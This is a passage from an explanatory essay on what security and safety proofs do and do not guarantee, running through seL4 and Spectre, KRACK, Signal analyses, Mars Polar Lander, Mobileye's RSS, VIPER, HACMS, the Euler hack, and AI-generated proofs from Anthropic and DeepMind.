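Sison describes two programs, a Trojan that has a secret and a Spy that the kernel forbids it to contact. They share no memory but do share the processor's caches. The Spy fills part of a cache with its own data. To send a 1, the Trojan uses enough memory to push that data out, and to send a 0 it does nothing. When the Spy runs again, it times its own memory accesses, and slow ones mean 1. The Trojan can therefore send the secret to the Spy without either program breaking an access rule.

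Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, doesn't need a cooperating Trojan. Processors guess which way a program will branch and start running that path early. If the guess is wrong, they cancel the results, but anything they fetched from memory stays in the cache. An attacker can provoke a wrong guess that makes the victim's code read a secret byte and use it to choose which of 256 memory locations to load. The processor cancels the results, but that location now loads faster than the others, which reveals the byte. In a model without caches or time, the cancelled work leaves no trace. Meltdown, a related attack disclosed at the same time, let applications read a kernel's memory on many processors. In April 2018, seL4 (2018) added a defence for x86-64 that keeps most of the kernel's memory out of reach while an application runs.

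A kernel needs hardware support to close timing channels. It must either give each domain its own part of a cache, or clear the cache between turns and then wait until a fixed time, because the time clearing takes can reveal what the last program did. Sison reports that the large outer caches can be divided, though this takes some memory, but the small ones inside each core can't. None of the x86 and Arm processors Qian Ge tested had instructions to clear all the state inside the core, so a kernel couldn't close some channels.

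Sison's group and ETH Zürich now have an experimental RISC-V processor with the missing instructions, and the group is extending the proofs to cover timing. Those proofs will apply only to hardware that has such instructions, which ordinary laptop processors lack.

### How an attack got past the proof for Wi-Fi

A security claim needs a *threat model*, which states what the attacker can do. The attacker in seL4's theorems can run any program on the kernel and make any request that its permissions allow, but can't use timing or interfere with the hardware. The hardware limit excludes physical tampering and also some attacks by ordinary software, such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring memory very rapidly. Heiser says that "all bets are off" if Rowhammer succeeds.

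Besides a threat model, a proof needs an accurate account of what the honest participants do when attacked. WPA2, for years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, shows what can happen without an accurate account. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point agree on a fresh encryption key by exchanging four messages, called the *four-way handshake*. Researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that let people within radio range decrypt traffic from most of the devices the two researchers tested.

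The phone starts using the key after the third message and confirms with the fourth. If the fourth doesn't arrive, the access point resends the third. An attacker who can intercept messages blocks the fourth, and the phone reinstalls the same key when the third message arrives again. This resets the packet counter that serves as the nonce, so the phone encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used.

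WPA2's usual cipher combines each packet M with a stream of bits K that depends only on the key and the nonce. The operation, written ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If two packets use the same stream, then

C₁ = M₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

The keystream has cancelled out, so an attacker who can guess the first packet can work out the second without learning the key. Much network traffic is predictable enough to guess.

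KRACK didn't refute the proof that the Wi-Fi handshake was secure. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a talk to the Wi-Fi industry, Vanhoef (2017) explains that "proven as secure" means that the negotiated key is secret, and under KRACK it stays secret. The encryption method had its own proof, which relied on nobody using a nonce twice. Nobody had proved the handshake and the encryption secure in combination. A later version of the slides, *key reinstallation attacks*, adds that the proofs didn't model retransmission. The attacker in such a proof may well be able to block messages, but gains nothing by it if the modelled access point never resends them.

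So the proof that the key is secret still held, but it did not follow that the traffic was secret. Much of the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) is about how the attack could have gone unnoticed for so long. The proof itself may have contributed, if people who heard that WPA2 was proven secure saw less reason to examine it. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, from Galois, a company that sells formal methods, concludes that standards may be too imprecise to guarantee security and that real devices may differ from the specification in the proof.

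In *Countering the Kracks Caused by Cracking the Counters* (2020), Cas Cremers and colleagues used a better model, which included retransmissions, counters and the encryption protocol. It was detailed enough to detect KRACK, and they proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

Signal's encryption has had a similar history. *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) examined the part of the protocol that gives each message a new key. Earlier computer-aided proofs had left out messages that arrive in the wrong order, which force a phone to store old keys for longer. The new analysis found three weaknesses in *forward secrecy*, the guarantee that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Signal's developers fixed all three.

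One was only in the specification, which includes sample code in Python. Before the first message, the recipient has no record of the sender's public key or of a current receiving key, and the code stores both as None. A message that gives None as its public key matches the empty record, so the code skips the step that would create a fresh key. It then calculates the decryption key from None, which anyone else could also do. Cheval and colleagues found no real program with this flaw, because in practice a key exchange comes first and fills the records differently. Earlier analyses had always included that exchange, so they missed the flaw. This is the reverse of the WPA2 case, where each part was secure alone but the combination wasn't.

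### The defenders' reply

The seL4 project argues that assumptions "are not limitations or problems". The proofs reduce what must be trusted to a short list, so an attacker has to exploit something on that list.

Timing is the strongest example. NICTA's slides from May 2013 include the words "doesn't cover timing channels" directly beneath the theorem. Spectre surprised most of the industry when it appeared almost five years later, but anyone who had read the slides already knew that the proof didn't protect against attacks of that type.

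Some evidence also suggests that the list keeps attackers out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an AI system had found 948 flaws in Linux that let a program with limited rights take control of the computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Anthropic also reported several faults in seL4, which the project fixed in version 17.0.0. The project says the faults were in unverified configurations or in code outside the scope of the proofs, where the defenders would expect them.

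This comparison makes formal verification look somewhat better than it is. Linux does far more than seL4, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would have fewer flaws than one of many millions even if nobody had proved anything about it. On an seL4 system, other programs must do much of what Linux does in its kernel. These programs are usually unverified, though the kernel limits the damage if one of them fails. The protection also lasts only while the proof's assumptions hold. A company that turns on DMA for an unverified driver, or uses several cores, may be running the verified source code in a setup the proof doesn't cover.

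The reply is weaker against omissions that nobody has noticed. People list an assumption only if they realise that the proof depends on it, and a reader of the 2005 proof would have had to know how Wi-Fi handles lost messages to see that retransmission was missing. One way to find such gaps is to compare the model with the running software. In *From Specs to Apps*, Said and Morio (2026) recorded the messages and cryptographic operations of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web and checked whether their formal models allowed each step. This exposed undocumented differences between WhatsApp's version of the Signal code and the original. They also state that they assume the app is honest but may have bugs, and that their method can't detect timing leaks, memory leaks or errors in code that didn't run during the test.

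## Does "provably safe" mean that nobody gets hurt?

Security proofs have to allow for an attacker, but machines also injure people when nobody is attacking them. A "provably safe" claim is usually much narrower than a promise that this won't happen, even though it sounds like one. One reason is that logicians and engineers mean different things by "safe".

### Safety in logic

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport divided the properties people prove about programs into two groups. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually does. "Bad" here means only "forbidden by the specification".

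Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the idea precise in 1985. Let σ be a run of the program, written as an endless sequence of states, and let σ[i] be its first i states. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ⊭ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that σ[i]β ⊭ P for every β,

where ⊭ means "violates" and β is any endless sequence of states that might follow. In other words, every violation happens by some definite point in the run, and nothing that comes later can repair it. *Defining Liveness*, a set of slides on Alpern and Schneider's paper of the same name, calls the bad event "irremediable".

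Suppose a digital photo frame must never show the same picture twice in a row. Breaking this rule would hurt nobody, but the rule is still a safety property, because any violation is complete as soon as the repeated picture appears.

The rule that an arbiter must eventually grant every request is a liveness property. However long a request has waited, the grant could still come, so no finite part of a run can show a violation. Adding a deadline of ten steps makes the rule a safety property, because if a request is still ungranted after the tenth step, nothing later can undo the violation. Many claims combine the two kinds. For example, functional correctness of the sorting routine means that it never returns a wrong list (safety) and that it eventually returns a list (liveness).

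The makers of a pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein might prove that it never delivers more than 5 millilitres in an hour. If a nurse loads a bottle ten times as concentrated as usual, the patient may die even though the pump stays within that limit. A pump that delivers nothing also stays within the limit, but it leaves the patient in pain.

### Safety in engineering

Engineers use "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable harm. Somebody has to judge which harms are unacceptable, and that judgement applies to the whole system. For the pump, the system includes the label on the bottle, the nurse and the hospital's rules for checking drugs. Engineers look for *hazards*, which are states of the system that can lead to injury or loss when combined with conditions around it. The hazard here is that the patient receives too much of the drug. The proof limits the volume of liquid,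 which is a good substitute for the amount of drug only if the concentration is right.

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has long argued that software can do everything its specification requires and still cause an accident. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five space mishaps from 1996 to 1999. She writes that in most cases the hardware and software components met their specifications, but their combined behaviour was disastrous.

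The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its guidance computers shut down as designed. Their software came from the Ariane 4 and still contained a function that the new rocket didn't need. During the flight, this function received a value it couldn't handle, and the guidance computer shut itself down. The designers had intended this response because they expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which a backup computer could cover. But the backup was processing the same value, so it shut down too.

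Two of Leveson's other cases fit her argument less well. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because ground software produced thruster data in English units when its interface specification called for metric. A Titan rocket put a satellite into a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant. A check against the specification would have caught the first mistake and perhaps the second. Verification can therefore prevent some losses, even though, as Leveson argues, a system can be unsafe when every component is correct.

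### Mars Polar Lander

Another of Leveson's cases is Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, investigated the loss. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board had "little doubt" that the engines had shut down too early, though it couldn't exclude other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent.

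Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface. In tests, the jolt of unfolding usually made the sensors give a false signal, lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings in a row.

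To guard against this, the system's requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. They also required the software to start reading the sensors much earlier, to keep the processor's load constant. When engineers transferred the requirements to the software specification, they kept the early readings but left out the ban on using them.

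JPL reconstructs what probably happened next:

1. A leg unfolds, its sensor gives two positive readings, and the software records a touchdown for that leg.
2. The false signal ends, but the software doesn't clear the record.
3. At 40 metres, the software checks for sensors that are stuck on. The sensor now reads correctly, so it passes.
4. The software finds a recorded touchdown from a healthy sensor and stops the engines.

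At that point the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second, and it would have hit the ground at about 22.

The software specification called for a landing signal after two consecutive positive readings from any "good" sensor, and the program did that. The specification's rules for the sensors did not require the readings to come from below 40 metres, so a proof that the program met those rules could well have succeeded.

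The engineers had several chances to find the fault. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signal, but the engineers who reviewed the code two weeks later didn't consider it, and the sensor specialist wasn't there. A year later they unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly, so the software didn't receive the signal. Technicians corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. Engineers found the fault only when one of them, testing the next Mars lander, pressed the "touchdown" button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down prematurely. They fixed it by adding one line of code that clears the record on every cycle.

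### Where dangerous software errors come from

Six years before the loss, Robyn Lutz of JPL published a study of software errors in two earlier spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of Lutz's paper, she examined 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that engineers had found during integration and system testing and that could have had "potentially significant or catastrophic effects". She traced each fault in the program back to a human mistake, and then to the flaw in the way people worked that had made the mistake likely.

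In about half of these errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software did something other than what the functional requirements called for. The main human cause was that people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing altogether. A proof can rule out departures from a formal specification, but it won't reveal a misunderstood or missing requirement if the specification has the same mistake or gap.

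Faults at the boundary between the software and the rest of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. On Mars Polar Lander, the people who tested the legs and the people who wrote the code apparently also communicated poorly with each other. Errors that weren't safety-related more often began later, in the design phase.

The study covers errors that testing caught in two spacecraft from one laboratory, so its percentages are weak evidence of what causes accidents today. The finding about missing requirements seems more likely to still hold. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complicated critical systems keep discovering requirements after the systems are in use.

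### Taking the properties from the hazards

Lutz still saw a use for formal methods in safety work. Her six recommendations include identifying hazards early and writing formal specifications alongside the English ones. Together, these two steps are the best reply to Leveson. In a *hazard analysis*, engineers start from a harm or loss and work backwards to the events that could cause it. They can then write a property that rules out each dangerous event and prove that the software satisfies it.

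For Mars Polar Lander, the hazard is that the engines stop while the lander is still high above the ground. One way to reach it is for the software to act on an early sensor reading. The property to prove is therefore:

*The software never stops the engines unless one sensor has given two positive readings in a row since the lander passed 40 metres.*

This is a safety property in Lamport's sense, and it also concerns a real loss. If engineers had given a model checker the program's logic and let the sensors produce any signal at any time, it would have found a violation in a few steps: two positive readings, a negative one, reaching the 40-metre mark, and engine shutdown. The engineers could have found this without knowing that unfolding legs cause false signals, as long as they didn't assume that false signals never occur.

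The mission came close to doing this. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and included a premature touchdown signal in it. JPL reports that the team had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described its software and testing. Leveson considers fault trees poorly suited to software because engineers developed them for parts that wear out at random. This tree did include the right failure, but nobody rigorously checked whether the software prevented it.

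Researchers have tried such combinations for decades. In *Experience Report*, Lutz and Ampo (1994) applied formal methods to the requirements for a spacecraft's fault-protection software. The dissertation *Addressing Off-Nominal Behaviors in Requirements for Embedded Systems* uses model checking to find out whether unplanned events in a system's surroundings could lead to an undesired state. NASA's software engineering handbook makes safety analysis part of the requirements work for safety-critical systems.

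A proof obtained this way covers only the hazards that people thought to list. Preventing one hazard can also worsen another, as the lock on the Airbus's thrust reversers did at Warsaw.

### A safe distance between two cars

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has tried to derive a provable form of safety for whole traffic situations. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper starts with how hard it is to show by road tests that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the planning software.

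RSS instead gives the car rules and proves what follows from them. Among the five common-sense rules behind it are "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". To make the rule about hitting from behind exact, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. For a moment the car behind does the worst thing it might do, which is to accelerate. Then it brakes, though perhaps only gently. The minimum safe distance is

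d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it accelerates during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least bᵣ, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

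Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. Then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The answer depends heavily on the two braking figures:

| Situation | Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Distance needed |
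|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8 | 56.5 m |
| Wet road weakens the rear car's braking | 3 | 8 | 76.7 m |
| Wet road weakens both cars' braking | 3 | 6 | 68.3 m |
| Front car has unusually good brakes | 4 | 10 | 61.5 m |
| Front car stops dead | 4 | no limit | 81.5 m |

If the rear car stays 56.5 metres behind the front car but can brake at only 3 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary front car at 11 metres per second, or about 40 km/h. The formula is still correct, but someone has entered the wrong braking rate.

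### What the theorem promises

According to the theorem about following another car, a car that responds properly will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, a proper response is to accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then brake at bᵣ or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. If the distance is still unsafe once the car has stopped, it must stay stopped.

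The proof covers each dangerous episode of the journey in turn. When the distance stops being safe, it is still just large enough for the proper response to avoid a collision, because the formula defines the safe distance that way. The episode ends when the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies to every later episode, so it covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the safety proof for motion along the road, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

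Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a self-driving car in general traffic never to be part of the *cause* of an accident. They explicitly reject the promise that it will never be in one, because a car with others on every side can't escape if one of them swerves into it. Avoiding all such situations would mean never leaving the car park. They base their goal on the legal "duty of care", which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

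"Safe" in RSS therefore means something close to "never to blame", and blame depends on the model's own definitions. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child. The rear car, 56.5 metres behind, brakes at 4 m/s² and runs into it at about 6 metres per second. Under RSS, the rear car has responded properly but the front car hasn't, because it braked harder than the model allows. Many people would find that verdict odd, and the collision is still harm in the engineering sense, whoever is responsible.

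Besides assigning blame, RSS requires a car to avoid an accident that somebody else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and stayed within the assumptions, a situation they call "utopia". This proof shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but it doesn't rule out collisions on actual roads, where some people tailgate or look at their phones.

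The theorem also covers only the car's driving decisions. It assumes that the hardware and software work without error. A car can't keep a safe distance from a lorry it fails to detect, and the paper addresses such perception errors with a separate, statistical argument.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high b_f makes the assumption more likely to hold but also makes the car keep so far back that it obstructs traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A regulator who picks 8 m/s² instead of 10 accepts some extra collisions in return for smoother traffic, and the proof is equally valid for either number.

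### Koopman's critique

The most detailed examination of the formula is *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), by Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, and two colleagues, Osyk and Weast. One of the colleagues worked for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, which also paid for the research. The paper confirms the formula for common situations but finds a case that it misses.

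The case arises when the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the same speeds and response time as in the example, the formula gives a safe distance of only 1.25 metres. But the gap can shrink by 3 metres during the one-second response time, so the cars may collide before the rear one begins to brake. The formula doesn't account for this because it compares only where the cars stop, which allows a result in which the rear car passes through the front one and stops behind it. The correction that Koopman and colleagues propose gives a distance of 7.5 metres, made up of 3 for the response time and 4.5 for the period until the two speeds are equal.

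Mobileye's proof assumes that bᵣ is smaller than b_f, which excludes this case, but the statement of the theorem leaves this assumption out. Anyone who copied the formula into a car's software without reading the proof could easily have missed it.

Their larger objection is that nobody knows the braking figures. The rear car can't detect whether the driver in front has fitted better brakes or tyres. Its own braking depends on wear, temperature, puddles, the slope of the road and whether it is turning, because tyres holding a curve have less grip left for stopping. Two cars on the same snowy road can also brake differently if one is on a cleared track and the other is on ice half a metre to the side. Conditions may change halfway through an emergency stop, when it is too late to increase the distance.

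A car that always assumed the worst conditions would be useless, because it would keep farther back than any driver would tolerate on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues calculate the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). It is 40.5 metres if both cars have good brakes and a good road surface, but 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip.

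Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour" or "patches of ice on a hill". Within each region the braking figures have firm limits, so engineers can prove that a distance is safe. The car estimates which region it is in and uses the corresponding distance. When it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, for instance, it would switch to a region with a longer distance before detecting any ice.

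They acknowledge that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", and to some extent it is. The proof for dry roads doesn't help a car that has failed to detect ice, and they leave the mathematics of choosing a region to future work. But engineers can at least measure how often a car identifies its region wrongly, whereas a single worst-case figure for all roads would hide this uncertainty. *Slow Down, Move Over* provides a related tool, using monitors derived from the formal model to measure how closely simulated cars follow it.

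Mobileye's paper had already answered part of this criticism. It treats the braking figures as assumptions that could fail, and proposes different values for different road conditions. But it doesn't explain the harder part, which is how a car would determine how much grip its tyres have at a given moment.

The model has nevertheless had some influence. In 2019 Koopman and colleagues reported that Mobileye was using it in its test fleet of self-driving cars. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites extensions for swerving and for uncertain perception. Also in 2022, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated driving should make about other road users. It lists the kinds of behaviour to consider, including how hard the car in front might brake, but doesn't set numerical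 values.

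## How have sellers, laboratories and the press used these phrases?

Engineers who use IEEE 2846 can see which assumptions a safety proof has to make about the car in front. Most other people hear of a proof through an advertisement, a company's announcement or a headline, which have little room to state the assumptions. Journalists often leave these out, though in the oldest well-known case the makers had already done so.

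### VIPER, the "proven correct" chip

In the 1980s the British Ministry of Defence wanted a microprocessor it could trust in aircraft, weapons and reactors. Cullyer writes in *Hardware integrity* that makers of commercial chips documented the instructions imprecisely and changed the internal design while a chip was on sale. Testing couldn't make up for this, because trying every combination of inputs and instructions on even the simplest microprocessor would take billions of years. The ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) therefore designed its own 32-bit chip, VIPER, and kept it simple enough for people to prove properties of the design.

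The plan was to describe the chip at four levels. The top level, T, specified what each instruction does. The next, M, broke each instruction into stages, such as fetching it from memory and carrying it out. B described the chip's main blocks and the connections between them, and G listed the individual logic gates. The argument for the design was a chain:

G implements B, B implements M, M implements T, so G implements T.

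If any link is missing, the conclusion doesn't follow.

*A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reported a machine-generated proof of the top link. Avra Cohn, who worked at Cambridge, then proved part of the next link and gave her report on it a more cautious title, "Correctness Properties of the Viper Block Model".

For the link down to the gates, RSRE relied largely on a method it called intelligent exhaustion. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, too many to test. But engineers can build it from 32 identical slices that each add two bits and a carry, so each slice has only eight possible inputs. They can test all eight, then argue that a chain of correct slices adds correctly. RSRE counted this as proof. Critics objected that the argument joining the pieces was informal, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

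Cullyer and Pygott wrote in *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (May 1987) that RSRE had used formal mathematical methods "throughout" to prove that the gate-level designs conformed to the top-level specification. Cohn's report on the top link had appeared four months earlier. Charter Technologies, a small English company, licensed the technology from the ministry, and promotional material described VIPER as the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design.

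Cohn responded in 1989 with the paper "The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification". She set out which links she had proved, and warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took such advertising to mean that the design could not fail. She also argued, much as Smith and Fetzer had, that a proof can't cover a physical chip or a designer's intentions. Nobody completed the formal verification of VIPER.

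Charter sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging among other things that nobody had proved the design correct. The ministry contested the claim, but Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. *The fangs of the VIPER*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, discussed the dispute in *Nature* in 1991.

MacKenzie noted that nobody had found a bug in the manufactured chips, so the lawsuit was about whether VIPER matched its description. The critics had the better case on that question. Intelligent exhaustion may count as proof, but it doesn't cover the link above it, which Cohn had proved only in part. The question was also about to matter in other contracts, because in April 1991 the ministry issued an interim standard, 00-55, that called for formal methods in safety-critical military software.

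### The "hacker-proof" helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme in 2012. Its best-known test involved Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. In the summer of 2015, a team of professional hackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer system that ran the camera. They had six weeks to reach the flight controls from there, and they failed. A similar attack would have been easy before the programme's engineers reworked the software.

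The engineers had proofs of several different things. The helicopter used the seL4 kernel, whose proofs of separation depend on the assumptions described earlier. Programmers wrote some of the new software in a language that rules out memory errors. Other researchers modelled the design of the whole system and proved that it had certain properties, provided that each component met its specification. Much of the remaining software, including the Linux system that handled the camera, had no proof, and the design only had to keep it away from the controls.

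DARPA staff described the software fairly carefully. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the programme, told reporters in 2014 that it was mathematically proved to be invulnerable to large classes of attack, which did not rule out other classes. *Quanta Magazine* headlined its 2016 article "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed", and *WIRED* republished it under a headline about "perfect, hack-proof code". The article itself described only "key parts" of the computer system as unhackable "with existing technology".

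Even that goes too far, because neither the test nor the proofs could establish it. The failed attack was good evidence, since the attackers were skilled and had a head start and plenty of time, but it was a test by one team over six weeks. The proofs cover every attack of certain kinds, but not stealing the ground station's key or transmitting false GPS signals. False signals could send the helicopter off course even if it followed its software perfectly and the proofs about who may write to the flight computer's memory still held.

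### "Verified" on a blockchain

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Some companies, including the one Tolmach and Klaus work for, prove things about these programs. But Etherscan, the main website for inspecting the Ethereum blockchain, uses the word "verified" for something much weaker. Its label means that somebody uploaded source code and Etherscan compiled it into the same program that is running on the blockchain.

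That is useful, because without it nobody could be sure which code to read. But code verified in this sense can still contain any kind of bug. The lending service Euler's code was verified in this way, and several firms had audited it, when an attacker took about $197 million from the service on 13 March 2023.

Euler's users deposited one kind of digital money and borrowed another. A user's deposits had to be worth sufficiently more than their debts, and functions that reduced deposits normally ended by checking this. The developers later added a function, without this check, that let users donate part of their deposit to Euler's reserves. The attacker built up a huge deposit and debt, then donated enough of the deposit to make the account insolvent. Euler offered a discount to anyone who took over an insolvent account's debts and deposits. The attacker did so from a second account and withdrew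 the profit, but most of the money was eventually returned.

The label established that "this source code compiles to this program", but depositors needed a property closer to "no action by a user can leave that user's own account insolvent". An attempt to prove the second property would have failed at the donation function.

### Anthropic and Theorem, October 2026

Anthropic opened its announcement of the proofs about 123 open-source libraries by stating that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs". It then said that formal verification could provide this guarantee. The company did the work with Theorem, a firm that specialises in formal methods.

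They proved only that 239 test programs exit normally. The programs were written for *fuzzing*, the practice of feeding a library random data until it crashes. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the number of different inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Covering all of them is a great achievement, but the proofs don't cover any library functions that the test programs never call.

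EconoTimes lists further conditions. Each program has a single thread (it does one thing at a time), a fixed amount of memory and all its code in one file. Applications often load libraries separately when they start. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, notes that the proofs don't cover problems from this kind of loading, from multiple threads or from misbehaving hardware.

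Claude's proofs are also limited to programs compiled for RISC-V, while most laptops and phones use x86 or Arm processors. Compiling the same library for an Arm phone produces a different program, which the proofs don't cover.

Readers can also easily misread "123 libraries" as the versions already installed on people's computers. EconoTimes reports that Claude patched bugs it found and that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, which implies that other targets did need them. Where a proof is about the patched code, people who haven't installed the patch can't rely on it. Anthropic presumably withheld some material to avoid revealing security holes that users hadn't yet patched. It is also publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, though companies seldom publish their failures.

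The bugs may be the most valuable result. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Someone who doubts a claim like this can run the program on the input that triggers the bug and see it fail, without reading a specification.

Some of the proofs covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It also generated an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed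 for roughly 850. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases. A headline calling this a "verified Python interpreter" would mislead anyone with one of those programs.

News reports disagree about the size of the proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, and OpenNET both give a total of 180 million lines, while Keles wrote of "a billion lines". OpenNET's figure of about 600,000 lines per program would come to 143 million for 239 programs, so 180 million is plausible and a billion is not. The length has little bearing on the value of the result, because language models often write long proofs where a person would find a short one, and a checker accepts both.

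Smith's headline describes the libraries as verified, although the proofs cover only crashes from selected entry points. The summary below it refers more accurately to "security properties". Lack of space doesn't excuse the headline, since the one in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, is shorter and states both what was proved and for how many entry points. Few people outside the field know what a fuzz-test entry point is, but readers puzzled by the term at least won't conclude that the libraries are perfect.

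Anthropic deserves credit for stating the scope exactly and including a chapter on limitations, and it never claimed that the libraries were free of bugs. Its opening is harder to defend, because it introduced the work as the answer to a need for bug-free code, which formal verification can't guarantee at any scale.

### Google DeepMind and Signal, November 2026

The proofs about Signal concern richer properties than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a group of AI agents that worked on libsignal, the library that Signal's apps use for encryption. One agent wrote specifications under human guidance. Others searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents established four kinds of property:

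- *Handshake secrecy*: outsiders can't work out the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- *Authentication*: a message that appears to come from a contact does come from that contact.
- *Forward secrecy*: stolen keys don't expose earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: after a theft of keys, the conversation becomes private again once the two phones have exchanged fresh ones.

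These properties are about the protocol, but Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that they hold for compiled code for AArch64, the kind of processor in most phones. They say this is the first time anyone has connected such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. The WPA2 proof, by contrast, covered only a description of the Wi-Fi handshake.

The verified code was a small program, or harness, linked to libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the harness sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, and that the study did not cover all of libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) says the proof also excludes group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side-channel leaks and key generation. WhatsApp uses Signal's protocol too, but the study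 did not cover its software.

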